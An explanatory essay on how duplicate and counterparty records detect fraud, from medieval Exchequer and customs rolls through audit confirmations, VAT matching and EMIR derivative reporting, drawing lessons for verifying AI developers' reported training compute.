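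The chancellor's side could also object to what the treasurer dictated. The clerk could correct him "with modesty", and if the treasurer insisted, the chancellor could take the dispute to the barons, the senior officials who sat as judges. Richard was himself the treasurer. When the pupil in his dialogue suggests that such close supervision insults the treasurer, the master answers that it saves him work and protects him from blame. Vernon, a later Exchequer official, was blunter in a treatise of 1642, excerpted by Linguistic DNA. He explained that the Crown did not entrust the great roll to the treasurer alone, and that the chancellor's deputy kept a counterpart "for controlment sake".

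A word-for-word copy protects well against slips of the pen and later tampering, but much less well against a false statement in the original, because the copyist will repeat it. The chancellor's clerk could tell if the treasurer left out a debt, because he kept the previous year's roll in front of him and read the sheriff's debts aloud from a sealed summons. He had no comparable evidence of what the treasury had received. Richard says that the chancellor shared responsibility for everything on the roll except those receipts, which seems to match what his staff could check.

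Henry II may have had this gap in mind when he added a third record-keeper, Thomas Brown, an Englishman who had held high office under the king of Sicily and fled after a change of ruler. Brown's scribe didn't fit on the bench, so he worked from a raised seat, looking down at the treasurer's roll. He sometimes misread it from that distance, but Richard thought this did little harm because officials compared all three rolls when they made corrections.

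Brown also had a clerk in the lower Exchequer, where the money came in. This clerk sat next to the treasurer's clerk and was free to write down what the treasury received and spent. If he wrote down what he saw rather than just copying his neighbour, he could have caught a false receipt that would have passed unnoticed into both other rolls.

Some historians have taken Brown's roll for an accurate copy of the other two, but Poole argues that it was a selection. He cites Richard's statement that the scribe took down what he needed and that the roll contained the rights of the kingdom and the secrets of the king. Poole compares the roll to the later memoranda rolls, in which officials noted sums due to the Crown so that the treasurer would not overlook them. If Poole is right, comparing the three rolls could have corrected only the entries Brown chose to include.

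Brown's roll depended on one man trusted by the king. He died in 1180, and Poole found no successor. The pipe rolls mention only Brown's wages and lands, so his responsible post at the Exchequer is known only from Richard's book. The chancellor's copy was part of the office routine and lasted far longer. The series survives, with gaps, from the 1160s to the 1830s.

The chancellor's independence from the treasurer depended on who held the two posts. When Stephen became king in 1135, the chancellor was the chief minister's son and the treasurer was the chief minister's nephew. A king could not have expected much rivalry between cousins in the two offices. Richard belonged to the same family and became treasurer after his father bought him the post for £400. None of this proves that anybody falsified a roll, and the surviving chancellor's rolls begin only after Stephen's reign.

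### The customs counter-roll

At the ports, collectors assessed merchants' cargoes and took the duty. The Crown appointed a separate official, the controller, to keep a parallel list of the cargoes, called a counter-roll. Mepham traces the word "control" to a contraction of "counter-roll". The spelling "comptroller" came later, through confusion with the French *compt*.

The best-known controller is the poet Geoffrey Chaucer. On 8 June 1374, Edward III appointed him controller of the customs and subsidy (an additional duty) on wool, hides and sheepskins in the port of London. Chaucer had to write his rolls in his own hand, stay at the port continually and do the work in person. He also kept one part of the cocket seal, which officials used to certify that a merchant had paid, so the collectors presumably could not issue a complete certificate without him.

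The controller had to write the rolls himself so that he wouldn't end up signing a copy of the collectors' account. Having to be at the port to write them made him more likely to know what was on the ships.

The Crown soon made the terms impossible to meet by sending Chaucer abroad. He went to France for 37 days in February and March 1377, and again that spring. From 28 May to 19 September 1378 he was on a mission to Lombardy, for which he claimed 115 days' wages. During these absences, either someone else kept the counter-roll or no one did. In 1385 the king allowed him a permanent deputy for the wool custom.

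Chaucer was also checking some of the most powerful men in the city. Cobb (1990) found in *The Overseas Trade of London* that seven of the 15 collectors of the wool custom under Richard II became mayor. Wool collectors often arranged loans to the Crown, which the king would repay from the wool duties, so a controller who accused a collector would have been accusing a man the king partly relied on for credit. One of these collectors, Nicholas Brembre, was a merchant, a mayor and an ally of the king. Hulbert, in *Chaucer's Official Life*, quotes a suggestion that Chaucer eventually lost his posts partly because of his official connection with Brembre. This is only a suggestion, but it shows that a biographer could see the controller as an associate of the collector he was checking.

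### How the customs rolls were compared

Cobb describes the system in London a century later. A merchant gave the collector's clerk a bill listing the goods and the ship. The clerk entered the details in the collector's account, then passed the bundle of bills and certificates to the controller's clerk, who wrote the counter-roll from the same papers but left out the amount of duty. From 1478 a third official, the surveyor, had a clerk who did the same. The National Archives' *How to look for records of... Medieval customs’ accounts* confirms that officials usually compiled all three sets of accounts.

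Cobb can tell that the clerks did not simply copy one another, because the surviving parallel accounts list the cargoes in different orders and differ in small details. The controller's clerk made his own record, but from documents that the collector's clerk had already handled, so his work fell somewhere between copying and witnessing.

This affected what the comparison could detect. If a merchant's bill listed 100 sacks of wool and the collector entered 60, the counter-roll would show the missing 40. If the collector's clerk threw the bill away before passing on the bundle, the cargo would be missing from both rolls. If the merchant had lied in the bill, both clerks would copy the lie. To catch either of these, another official, the searcher, had to inspect the ship and compare its cargo with the certificates.

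The rolls went to the Exchequer at the end of the year, and the collectors, controller and surveyor usually appeared in person. The court assigned the auditor openly, so that the collectors could not choose a friend. Cobb quotes a description of the auditor as "worse than a demon unless propitiated with great gifts", which suggests that gifts could still influence him. The auditor checked the collectors' account against those of the controller and surveyor. The collectors then had to prove what they had done with the money, using tallies, royal orders and receipts.

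### Bribery and smuggling

Wool was the obvious thing to smuggle. In the late fifteenth century English merchants paid duty of about 25% of its value and foreigners paid at least 33%, compared with 2% to 6% on most other goods. Wool was also bulky, so a smuggler who took much of it through a busy port usually needed an official to ignore it.

Many people smuggled wool. The Crown issued at least 189 commissions, appointments and orders about wool smuggling between 1336 and 1358. In 1341 the Exchequer investigated a fleet that had carried wool to Dordrecht for the king four years earlier, and concluded that merchants had smuggled 2,500 extra sacks aboard. At York in the autumn of 1343, 104 people paid fines for illegal exports. The customs rolls did not show wool that had never passed through the customs house, and much of the evidence in this period came from local juries and officials who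 stopped boats.

Appointing another supervisor did not always help. In 1342 the Crown sent Nicholas Carlisle to watch the weighing of wool at Hull and prevent fraud. The next year, three juries accused him of taking gifts, one of them worth £20, to let about 100 sacks through without duty. In London, the mayor who led an inquiry into smuggling had illegally exported 32 sacks himself.

The fifteenth-century evidence is more mixed. Early in Edward IV's reign, London's mercers, who dealt in textiles, were bribing or "entertaining" customs officials. In 1481 two collectors lost their posts after being accused of letting a Genoese merchant land 100 bales of dye unassessed. Under Henry VII a controller of the wool custom had to pay £100 for being absent from his post, which Chaucer's terms had forbidden. Two other collectors failed to account for anything they received between 1494 and 1496.

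Cobb nevertheless concludes that evasion was too small to make the accounts useless as a guide to general trends in trade. Of 125 prosecutions of customs officials in the kingdom under Henry VII, only 12 were in London, by far the busiest port. But a low number of prosecutions can mean either that officials were honest or that there was little interest in catching dishonest ones. Under Edward IV, 104 of the 312 cases against London merchants fell between the summer of 1478 and the spring of 1480, when the first surveyor had just arrived and the king was demanding arrears. That concentration probably reflects stricter enforcement more than a change in the merchants' honesty.

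In 123 of those 312 cases, Cobb could identify the informers as customs officials. Most of these were searchers or people who worked for them, so the staff who inspected cargoes seem to have exposed more smuggling than the clerks who compared lists. This is partly because a searcher normally received half the value of any goods forfeited. The controller had no such reward. In 1466 he earned £20 a year, half as much as each of the collectors he was checking.

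### The foot of the fine

In medieval law, a "fine" was a final agreement that ended a lawsuit over land. The king's court had long recorded such agreements in two copies, one for each party. If the copies later disagreed, a judge could tell that somebody had altered one of them, but not which.

In July 1195, under the chief minister Hubert Walter, the court began to make three copies. A clerk wrote the same text three times on one sheet of parchment, twice side by side and once across the bottom, then cut the pieces apart along a wavy line. Each party took one of the upper copies, and the court sent the bottom one, the "foot of the fine", to the royal treasury. According to a note on the back of the first foot, the new form was meant to give the treasurer a record to keep.

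If an heir later produced a copy that included an extra field, the court could send for the foot, the third copy kept in the treasury, and check whether the wording matched and the cut edges fitted. The foot also protected people outside the agreement, because two parties who changed both their copies, perhaps to take in a neighbour's meadow, would still have had to alter the one in the treasury.

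The clerk had seen the parties make their agreement, but he had no particular knowledge of whether it was honest. In many cases a buyer and seller staged a lawsuit to get the secure record that came at the end of it, and the price written in the fine and preserved in the archive was not necessarily the price paid. A more serious abuse was for somebody to appear in court under a landowner's name and give the land away. The foot would still have matched the other two copies, so comparing them would not have revealed the fraud. Parliament made this impersonation a felony in the 1620s.

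The treasury was a neutral place to keep the foot because the king usually had no stake in which of two subjects owned a field. Where the Crown had a claim to the land, the treasury was not neutral, and the other party had good reason to keep its own copy safe.

### Who held the record, and how it was made

Two separate choices affected what each of these records could prove: who kept it, and what its maker had to work from.

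| Second record | Who made it | Who kept it | What the maker worked from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock of the tally | Exchequer officials | The payer | The payment, at least at first |
| Chancellor's roll | Chancellor's scribe | A rival official | The treasurer's roll |
| Brown's roll | Brown's scribe and clerk | The king's confidant | The treasurer's roll and perhaps the receipts themselves |
| Customs counter-roll | Controller or his clerk | A rival official | In fifteenth-century London, merchants' bills |
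| Foot of the fine | Court clerk | A neutral archive | The agreement made in court |

The payer was the most reliable keeper of a record in his own favour. A sheriff who lost his tally might have to pay twice, so he needed no instruction to keep it safe. He would not have volunteered a record showing that he owed more, and the Exchequer did not rely on him for one.

A rival official could look for that kind of omission, and the chancellor even had a procedure for challenging the treasurer. But such an official was protecting the king's money, not his own, so the check depended on his caring about the job. He could also be absent, related to the person he was checking, or open to bribes. Keeping a roll in an archive reduced the risk of favoritism and bribery, but the roll was useful only once somebody had a reason to consult it.

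The lies a second record could expose depended on whether its keeper copied the first record or witnessed the events himself. A copy made at the time reveals later changes to the first record. Only a person who saw the money, the wool or the parties has grounds to object that the first record was wrong from the beginning. The English Crown found copying much easier to sustain. A scribe could copy the treasurer's roll without leaving his bench, and his successors did so for more than six centuries. Witnessing required a trustworthy person to be present every day, and the king sent Chaucer to France within three years of appointing him to do this.

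## What did double-entry bookkeeping and outside auditors add?

Italian merchants used double-entry bookkeeping to catch many errors within a single set of books, without paying a rival official to keep a second roll. Double entry pairs every debit with an equal credit, so an error in either one makes the totals unequal. But the totals can be equal even if a transaction never took place. To check that it had, merchants had to compare their books with those of the firms they dealt with, and auditors eventually began writing to those firms directly.

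### From the Farolfi ledger to Pacioli

*Coming of age of double entry* (Lee, 1977) identified the earliest commercial example of double entry then known, a ledger from 1299–1300 kept by a branch of Giovanni Farolfi & Company, a Florentine firm trading in Provence. Every item has a debit and a credit, and the bookkeeper tried seriously to balance the accounts each year. *The emergence of double entry bookkeeping* (Sangster, 2025) has since identified the method in a ledger that Florentine bankers kept in 1211, though nobody knows why they adopted such a detailed system.

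In 1494 Luca Pacioli, a Franciscan friar, published the first printed treatise on double entry, as part of a mathematics textbook. It described a method Venetian merchants already used. To test a ledger, he told merchants to add up all the debits and all the credits and look for a mistake if the totals differed. He also complained that some merchants kept two sets of books, one to show buyers and the other to show sellers, which this test could miss because both sets could balance.

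### What a balanced ledger can detect

On 3 May 1438, the Borromei bank in Bruges paid £49 in Flemish money to the valet of a client, Ubertino de' Bardi & Partners, at the fair in Bergen-op-Zoom. Queen Mary University of London's *medieval accounting*, a guide to the bank's ledgers, explains the two entries for this payment. The bookkeeper debited the client's account, because the client now owed the bank £49 more, and credited the account for cash at the fair, because the coins had left the bank.

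The table shows five ways in which a careless or dishonest clerk could have got this payment wrong.

| What the clerk does | Does the ledger balance? | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Writes £49 in one account and £94 in the other | No | Adding up the ledger |
| Debits the Bardi but forgets the cash entry | No | Adding up the ledger |
| Leaves out the payment entirely | Yes | Counting the cash |
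| Debits another client by mistake | Yes | Either client's own books |
| Invents the payment and pockets £49 | Yes | The Bardi's own books |

An invented payment is the hardest of these to find from inside the bank, because the ledger balances and matches the cash. A clerk might not even need to handle cash, because most of the bank's transactions were transfers between accounts, made on a client's written or spoken order, with no coins to count.

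The Borromei ledgers contain mistakes that nobody noticed at the time. Bookkeepers also occasionally put one half of a transaction in a separate "secret book", so the main ledger did not balance on its own.

Double entry is still very useful against ordinary errors. Ian Grigg, a designer of digital payment systems, first built a system that recorded each payment only once. Grigg (2005) recalls in *Triple Entry Accounting* that errors appeared within weeks and that the system could not support more than 20 accounts. A double-entry version replaced it in 1996 and had not lost a transaction by the time Grigg wrote the paper.

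Grigg adds that double entry makes fraud easier to trace, because a false amount has to come from a named account. In the Bruges example, the dishonest clerk has to charge the £49 to somebody. Anyone who doubts the payment can see from the ledger that they should ask the Bardi.

### Nostro and vostro accounts

A bank recorded the money that a foreign firm held for it in a nostro ("ours") account. The foreign firm recorded the same money in its own ledger, as a vostro ("yours") or loro ("theirs") account. The Borromei bookkeepers wrote these entries in two columns, one for each currency, so they could compare the foreign column directly with the other firm's figures.

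These accounts are the closest commercial ancestor of mirrored ledgers, and each firm stood to lose money if it accepted the other's mistake.

In an invented example, a Bruges bank has 500 ducats with a firm in Venice. The bank sends a letter ordering a payment of 80 ducats and deducts the sum at once, so its nostro account shows 420. Before the letter arrives, the Venetian firm takes a fee of 2 ducats and pays out 30 on another letter that seems to come from Bruges. Its ledger shows 468.

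The total difference of 48 ducats doesn't equal the amount of any one of the three causes, so the firms have to compare individual entries. The 80-ducat difference will disappear when the letter arrives, and the bank can accept the fee and record it. But if the bank never ordered the payment of 30 ducats, the two firms have a real dispute, and one of them will have to bear the loss.

Delays in the post could last for months. In one Borromei entry, a bill of exchange for 800 scudi, worth about £297 in Flemish money, left Bruges on 5 February. The two merchants in Barcelona had until 11 April to pay it. The bank recorded the sum straight away, so its books could differ from those in Barcelona for 65 days without a mistake on either side.

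When Borromei bookkeepers found an entry in the wrong account, they cancelled it with an entry on the opposite side and wrote it in the right account. The bank and a client could also agree on the balance, close the account and immediately open a new one. Banks today do much the same with electronic statements. Software pairs the entries, staff investigate any left over, and the bank that made the mistake posts a correction.

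A verifier matching chip-hours would follow the same steps. But banks reconcile these accounts to protect themselves, and both banks can see the results. A shareholder or regulator normally sees neither ledger and depends on an auditor to check them. Until 1939, American auditors could approve a company's accounts without asking its customers whether they owed it anything.

### McKesson & Robbins

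McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, reported more than $87 million of assets for 1937. It had invented about $19 million of them: $10 million of inventory, $9 million of money owed by customers and $75,000 in the bank. After the fraud came to light in December 1938, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, held hearings. Its summary, reprinted in the SEC's *Accounting Series Releases* (1968), describes a foreign drug business that existed only on paper.

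McKesson's president, who called himself Frank Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica, who had convictions for commercial fraud. His three brothers helped him under false names. McKesson supposedly bought drugs from five Canadian suppliers, which stored them until a sales agent found customers overseas. A private bank in Montreal supposedly paid the suppliers and collected the customers' money. The suppliers, the agent and the bank were fictitious or fronts, and one brother ran their offices and bank accounts. The customers were real firms, but they had never done this kind of business with McKesson.

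A false sale entered as a debit to a customer and a credit to sales would still have left the ledger in balance. In 1937 McKesson's ordinary accounting staff recorded $18.2 million of false sales alongside genuine ones. The false transactions also involved some real cash. Over the years McKesson paid out about $24.8 million in them, and all but $2.9 million came back, disguised as customers' payments or as transfers from the Montreal bank.

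The auditor, Price Waterhouse, had worked for Coster's companies for 14 years. It did collect some outside evidence. The American Institute of Accountants (1939), the profession's national body, told its members that the auditors had testified that they received letters by post, directly from the five suppliers, confirming how much stock the suppliers held. These letters were apparently forged.

The auditors never wrote to the customers. According to their testimony, Coster asked them not to, and they thought it unnecessary because the accounts looked excellent. The customers seemed to pay promptly, there were no bad debts, and the sales agent had guaranteed McKesson against losses of up to $900,000. The guarantee covered only a tenth of the fictitious debts and was worthless anyway. Baxter (1999), in *McKesson & Robbins*, traces the omission to 1924, when Price Waterhouse accepted the audit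 on the understanding that it would neither inspect stock nor write to debtors.

The 1937 audit took 21,000 hours, but about 97% of the auditors' time went to parts of the company not involved in the fraud. Price Waterhouse argued that no practical system could defeat a conspiracy led by a company's chief executive, and that such cases were too rare to justify much more auditing. The SEC replied that alert auditors should have noticed such a large overstatement. It wanted auditors to look at the goods and write to the customers. It did not think they needed to check every transaction, since this would mostly have meant reading more forged documents.

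The profession had already changed its rules by the time the SEC reported. The American Institute of Accountants' *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948) reprints the new rules as they stood in October 1939. Where the amounts were significant, auditors had to attend stock counts and confirm debts directly with the customers who owed them, "wherever practicable and reasonable".

Letters to McKesson's customers would probably have exposed the fraud, because a real company has good reason to object to a letter about a debt it does not owe. Letters from the suppliers were useless because the Musica brothers controlled the suppliers. Attending a stock count at McKesson's own warehouse would not have helped much after about 1935, because the drugs were supposedly in Canada. The new rules still let auditors rely on a custodian's written confirmation, but called for further inquiries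 if the stock was a large part of the company's assets.

### Parmalat and Wirecard

Parmalat, an Italian dairy group, claimed that its Cayman Islands subsidiary Bonlat had €3.95 billion in an account at Bank of America in New York at the end of 2002. The SEC alleged that Bonlat's auditors approved its financial statements on the basis of a forged bank confirmation. The document was dated 6 March 2003, according to *Will Parmalat become the Enron of Europe?*, an article on the finance site CFO. On 17 December 2003, Bank of America told Bonlat's auditor, Grant Thornton, that Bonlat had no such account and disowned the document. Parmalat filed for bankruptcy protection a week later.

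The check failed in the communication between the bank and the auditor. Bank of America had never written the confirmation, so it had not lied for its customer. The fraud collapsed when the bank itself answered the auditor in December.

Parmalat's internal records could not have revealed this. The SEC's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that the company's finance chief, Fausto Tonna, admitted that Bonlat's assets, books and bank statements were all made up. Parmalat's subsidiaries also recorded fictitious sales to other entities the group controlled. Agreement between the buyer's and seller's books would not have shown that these sales were real, because the same managers were behind both.

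Confirming the bank balance would have exposed only part of the fraud. Parmalat reported debts of €6.4 billion in September 2003 when it owed at least €14.3 billion, partly because it had left some debts out of its books. An auditor who asks about each item on a company's list may find a false asset, but will not hear from a lender missing from the list. This limit matters more for training compute, because a developer near a threshold would want to omit chip time rather than invent it.

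At Wirecard, a German payments company, the evidence of the bank balances came through a third party. Wirecard claimed to have €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its balance sheet, in Asian bank accounts that a trustee managed for it. In June 2020 its auditor, EY, refused to approve the 2019 accounts because it could not confirm that the money existed. The two Philippine banks named in the paperwork said that Wirecard was not a customer and that the documents were false. Wirecard filed for insolvency a week after EY's refusal.

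EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for earlier years, when the money was supposedly at a bank in Singapore. According to press reports in June 2020, EY relied from 2016 to 2018 on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard, and did not ask the bank directly. If so, this failure differed from the one at Parmalat, where the auditor accepted a forged reply in the bank's name.

### What US auditors must do now

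The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets auditing rules for companies listed in the United States. It has replaced its old standard on confirmation, partly because auditors and banks increasingly communicate electronically and through intermediaries. Its inspectors were also still finding problems with the way auditors used confirmations (Federal Register, 2023). The new standard, *AS 2310*, applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025.

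AS 2310 requires auditors to check cash held by others and money owed by customers, either by obtaining confirmation or by looking directly at records kept by a knowledgeable outside source. If experience suggests that neither is feasible for customers' debts, the auditor can instead use indirect evidence, such as later payments or a carrier's shipping documents. The standard makes no similar exception for cash.

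The auditor has to choose which items to confirm, send the requests and receive the replies directly. If a reply goes to the company instead, the auditor should ask the sender to resend it directly to the auditor. A spoken answer does not count as a reply. A reply from an unexpected address, or one without a signature, may mean that somebody has intercepted the request. The auditor may use an intermediary to carry messages, but only after checking its safeguards, and not if the company could override them through ownership, a contract or some other relationship.

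These rules work well against a forgery like Parmalat's, provided the auditor finds the bank's address independently. They would not necessarily have exposed McKesson's suppliers, whose letters went straight to the auditors' offices. AS 2310 therefore also directs auditors to consider whether the person replying is knowledgeable and unbiased, and whether they have any motive to mislead. That judgement could also decide a case like Wirecard's, because a trustee who supposedly holds the money does more than pass on messages, and an auditor might accept the trustee's own word for the balance.

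Erben and colleagues describe a voluntary route for the EU, in which a developer requests its cloud data and uses it as proof of compliance. That route would fall short of this standard if the data reached the regulator through the developer. The regulator would need to receive the records directly from the provider.

AS 2310 also describes a "blank form", which asks the other party to fill in the amount instead of confirming a printed one. Blank forms may produce better evidence, but fewer people reply because the forms take more effort to complete. A verifier could likewise ask a provider how many chip-hours it supplied, without revealing that the developer had recorded 83 million. The commitments described earlier serve the same purpose.

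### Triple-entry accounting

Grigg's 2005 paper proposes a record that both parties share with a third. Suppose Alice wants to pay Bob €100 through Ivan, who runs the payment system. Alice writes an instruction and adds a digital signature, a code that only the holder of her secret key can produce and that anyone can check. Ivan makes the transfer in his books, signs a receipt that contains Alice's signed instruction, and sends copies to Alice and Bob. All three now hold the same record, and changing any detail would invalidate the signatures.

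Each party can still use the receipt to make ordinary double entries in its own books. Grigg calls the combination triple entry because Alice, Bob and Ivan each keep their pair of entries together with the receipt.

An updated version of the paper, Grigg's *Triple Entry Accounting* (2024), credits the name to Todd Boyle, who worked on accounting for small businesses. Boyle observed that every record of a trade in one firm has a matching record in the other, and asked why the two could not be a single shared record. This would remove most reconciliation work, because the firms would have no discrepancies to explain.

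The main criticism is that a signature proves what the parties agreed, not what happened. Grigg largely concedes this, describing a digital signature as evidence that a computer received and marked some information at a certain time, and saying that later errors will show up if the record was correct to begin with. This limitation matters little for digital cash, because the entry in Ivan's system is itself the payment. But a receipt for 1,000 chip-hours describes the work of physical machines, so it can be wrong even if everybody has signed it.

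The older frauds suggest that signed receipts might prevent forgery of another party's records, but not fraud in which that party helps. Parmalat's forgers could imitate a letter from Bank of America, but they could not have produced a valid digital signature without the bank's secret key, so signed receipts might have stopped them. At McKesson, the brother who ran the five suppliers would have held the suppliers' keys and could have signed for every imaginary shipment. This is a narrower claim than Grigg's in 2024, that signed receipts would have prevented or substantially reduced a long list of scandals, including Enron, Madoff and FTX.

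For a verifier, a shared receipt also has a weakness that matters little to Alice and Bob. If a provider separately records 1,000 chip-hours and a developer records 600, the mismatch may expose the developer. If the two firms instead agree on a single receipt for 600, all three copies will match and the signatures will be valid, but the records will not show the missing 400. The third party adds evidence about the chips only if it can observe them itself.

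Receipts can also go missing. Grigg acknowledges that an auditor needs to know whether the set is complete, and suggests a blockchain, a shared list in which each batch of records contains a fingerprint of the one before. If someone removed a receipt, its batch would no longer match the fingerprint in the next one. But if a provider and a developer never created a receipt for some of the chip time, the list would not show that anything was missing.

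## How well does two-sided reporting to an authority work today?

Some authorities routinely collect a second record by requiring both parties to a transfer to report it, whereas an auditor who writes to a company's customers gets one only for the items the auditor chooses to check. Tax offices require both reports for sales between firms, the EU for financial derivatives, nuclear inspectors for shipments of uranium and plutonium, and a transparency initiative for oil and mining revenue. These systems have run for years, and their results show how much comparison achieves when the reports come from thousands of firms with mixed motives.

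### Value-added tax

Value-added tax (VAT) is a sales tax that every firm in a supply chain charges on its sales, deducting the tax it paid on its purchases. For example, with a VAT rate of 20% and prices given before tax, a sawmill might sell timber to a furniture maker for €1,000, the maker might sell tables to a shop for €2,500, and the shop might sell them to households for €4,000.

| Firm | Tax charged on sales (€) | Tax deducted on purchases (€) | Paid to the state (€) |
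|---|---|---|---|
| Sawmill | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Furniture maker | 500 | 200 | 300 |
| Shop | 800 | 500 | 300 |

Suppose the sawmill leaves the sale out of its return and keeps the €200. The furniture maker will still want an invoice so that it can claim its deduction and owe €300 instead of €500. If the tax office looks for the sale behind that claim, it will find that the sawmill never declared it.

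Tax offices differ in how thoroughly they compare buyers' and sellers' records. In many countries, firms file only totals, and inspectors look at individual invoices during an audit. India compares individual invoices routinely. Since January 2022, an Indian buyer has been able to deduct the tax on a purchase only if the supplier has reported the invoice. Buyers therefore press their suppliers to report, but an honest buyer can still lose a deduction because a supplier didn't.

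Pomeranz (2015), in *No Taxation without Information*, used two randomised experiments among more than 400,000 firms in Chile to test whether the paper trail from invoices discourages tax evasion. In one, the tax authority warned randomly chosen firms that it would monitor them more closely. The warnings had less effect on transactions with a paper trail, as expected if invoices already deter firms from misreporting sales to other firms.

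The evidence is indirect because it covers only how firms react to a threat. It does not show how many sales the buyer and seller had agreed to keep off their books, and a warning to one of them might not have changed that number.

In the other experiment, Pomeranz found that enforcement against a firm also made its suppliers more compliant. A firm that expects an audit wants a proper invoice for everything it has bought, and a supplier that issues one has to declare the sale. One audit can therefore improve the records of several firms that the auditors never visit.

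The chain is weakest at the final sale. A household cannot deduct the €800 it pays on the tables, so it has no use for an invoice and may accept a discount for cash. If the shop leaves the sale out of its tax return, no buyer's claim will contradict the return.

The shop does have to limit how much it hides. If it declared no sales but still claimed its €500 deduction, it would be asking the state for a refund while apparently selling nothing. It could instead hide €1,500 of sales, which carry €300 of tax, and reduce its bill to zero. To hide more without attracting attention, it would need to buy some of its tables without an invoice. The furniture maker would then have unrecorded sales of its own and less reason to insist on invoices for its timber. Evasion can spread up the chain this way, as enforcement did in Chile.

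Some governments try to give shoppers a reason to ask for a receipt. The Brazilian state of São Paulo, for example, has refunded part of the tax to shoppers who give their taxpayer number at the till, and entered them in a lottery. This creates a second record of the sale, which the ordinary tax does not do.

Matching is also little help against a seller that reports a sale and then disappears without paying the tax. The buyer's claim agrees with the seller's invoice, so the state gives the buyer credit for tax that the seller never paid. European tax authorities call this missing-trader fraud. The goods are real in some versions, but sometimes the two firms have invented the sale.

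### What Ecuadorian firms did when the figures disagreed

After a comparison finds a discrepancy, the tax authority still has to change what somebody pays. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) examines this step for Ecuador's tax on company profits. In 2011 and 2012, the authority told almost 8,000 firms that they had declared less revenue than third parties had reported for them, and asked them to file amended returns. In 24% of filings, the firm declared less revenue than third parties had reported.

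Most of the firms did not respond. The authority had found the discrepancies, but a letter about them was not enough to make firms correct their returns.

Firms that did respond declared more revenue, matching the third-party figure when the letter gave it. But Carrillo and colleagues found that they also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue. A firm that added $100,000 of revenue would typically have added $96,000 of costs, leaving $4,000 of extra profit to tax. At a 25% tax rate, it would owe another $1,000, compared with $25,000 if its reported costs had stayed the same.

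Some of those costs may have been real. A shop that hides part of its sales may also hide the purchases behind them, as in the VAT example, and would have to add both back to correct its return. But the true costs were very unlikely to match the added revenue so closely. Carrillo and colleagues interpret the pattern as firms offsetting the added revenue by overstating their costs, which the authority could not easily verify. A developer could do much the same by accepting the provider's count of chip-hours and relabelling some of its training as other work.

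Firms settled on the third-party figure even though it was only a lower limit on their revenue, since a firm might also have had customers who reported nothing. By telling firms what it knew, the authority showed them how much they had to admit. Auditors who send blank confirmation forms avoid giving that information away.

### Two reports in Europe, one in America

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators wanted to know who owed what to whom under these contracts. The EU's rules, known as EMIR, require both parties to report each contract by the end of the next business day. The reports go to a trade repository, a company that collects them for the authorities.

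*Pairing and matching under EMIR Refit*, a guide by TRAction, a firm that files such reports for others, describes how one repository compares them. The repository first pairs the two reports using the transaction's unique identifier and the identities of both parties. It then compares their details field by field to see whether they match. If a bank and an airline report the same €10 million contract under different identifiers, their reports will not pair, even if they agree on everything else. If the reports pair but the airline entered €1 million, they will not match.

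In the United States, only one party to a swap reports it. Under *Determination of which counterparty must report*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, the swap dealer reports if only one party is a dealer. If neither is, the duty falls to a "major swap participant", or if there is none, to a financial firm. Parties of equal rank agree on which of them will report.

This spares smaller firms the work and gives the job to the party likely to have the better systems. But the regulator receives only one version of the trade. The reporting firm has to check the repository's data against its own books from time to time, which can reveal a typing error or a failed transmission. If the firm has misunderstood the contract, its books and its report will contain the same mistake, so this check won't reveal it.

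The EU system is very large. In its *2025 Report on Quality and Use of Data* (2026), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which supervises the repositories, counts 184,000 reporting parties, 13.8 billion reported events in the life of contracts during 2025, and an average of 35.6 million open positions.

The comparison worked badly in its early years. FX Markets' *Data reveals Emir swaps report matching rates at 40%* reported that four trades in ten matched properly, which was better than some in the industry had feared. FX Markets believed this was the first official figure since EMIR reporting began in 2014.

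The rates have since improved considerably. The table gives the shares of records that ESMA flagged as faulty.

| Problem | Mid-2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The two parties report different numbers of open trades with each other | About 30% | 10–12% |
| The two parties report different numbers of open positions with each other | About 55% | 10–12% |
| A report has no partner | About 30% | 10–12% |

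The improvement looks larger than it is because it is measured from 2024, when firms had just switched to a new reporting format and were still learning to use it. ESMA attributes much of the improvement to that format, which all repositories now share, and to standard product identifiers. National regulators also pursued the firms with the worst data. The remaining 10–12% of some 35 million open records still amounts to roughly four million records.

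Two reports that have been paired may still differ. In *Why streamlining of transaction reporting by adoption of Single Sided Reporting*, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade body whose members include many of the firms that have to report, says that 92.3% of reports at one leading repository paired and 81.2% matched. ISDA does not explain whether the 81.2% is a share of all reports or only of those that paired. If it is a share of those that paired, about 75% of all reports would have both paired and matched.

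ISDA argues that such rates make the data look worse than they are, because two firms can describe the same contract differently while agreeing on what it is worth. The 2024 format has more than 90 fields to compare, almost three times as many as before, and another 61 followed two years later. Adding fields can lower the match rate even if firms are just as careful. Suppose two firms agree on any given field 99.8% of the time, their errors are independent, and reports match only if every field agrees. With 90 fields, 84% of pairs would match, but with 151 fields, only 74% would.

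One field contains the name of the underlying index as free text, so "Euro Stoxx 50" and "EURO STOXX 50 Index" might count as a disagreement. ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026) proposes to be less strict about this field.

These rates mostly measure clerical accuracy. A bank and an airline usually have no reason to hide their contract from the regulator, and each wants the other to honour it. A fall in mismatches therefore helps anyone using the data, but it is weak evidence of how two-sided reporting would perform against a party that wanted to deceive.

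### What happens to the mismatches

A regulator cannot tell from a mismatch which party made the error, so if the parties are in different countries, both countries' regulators may need to get involved.

In one recent round, ESMA asked 18 national regulators to contact 86 firms about 228 problems. A year later, the number of misreported contracts had fallen by at least half for 149 of those problems (65%). This was a much better response than Ecuador's tax authority got to its letters. Most of these firms were probably correcting mistakes that had earned them nothing, while the tax authority was asking firms for money.

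Regulators rarely punish bad reports. ESMA counted two sanctions under the EMIR reporting rule across the EU in 2024, down from seven in 2023. The fines totalled €90,000, which is unlikely to deter a large bank.

### Is the second report worth its cost?

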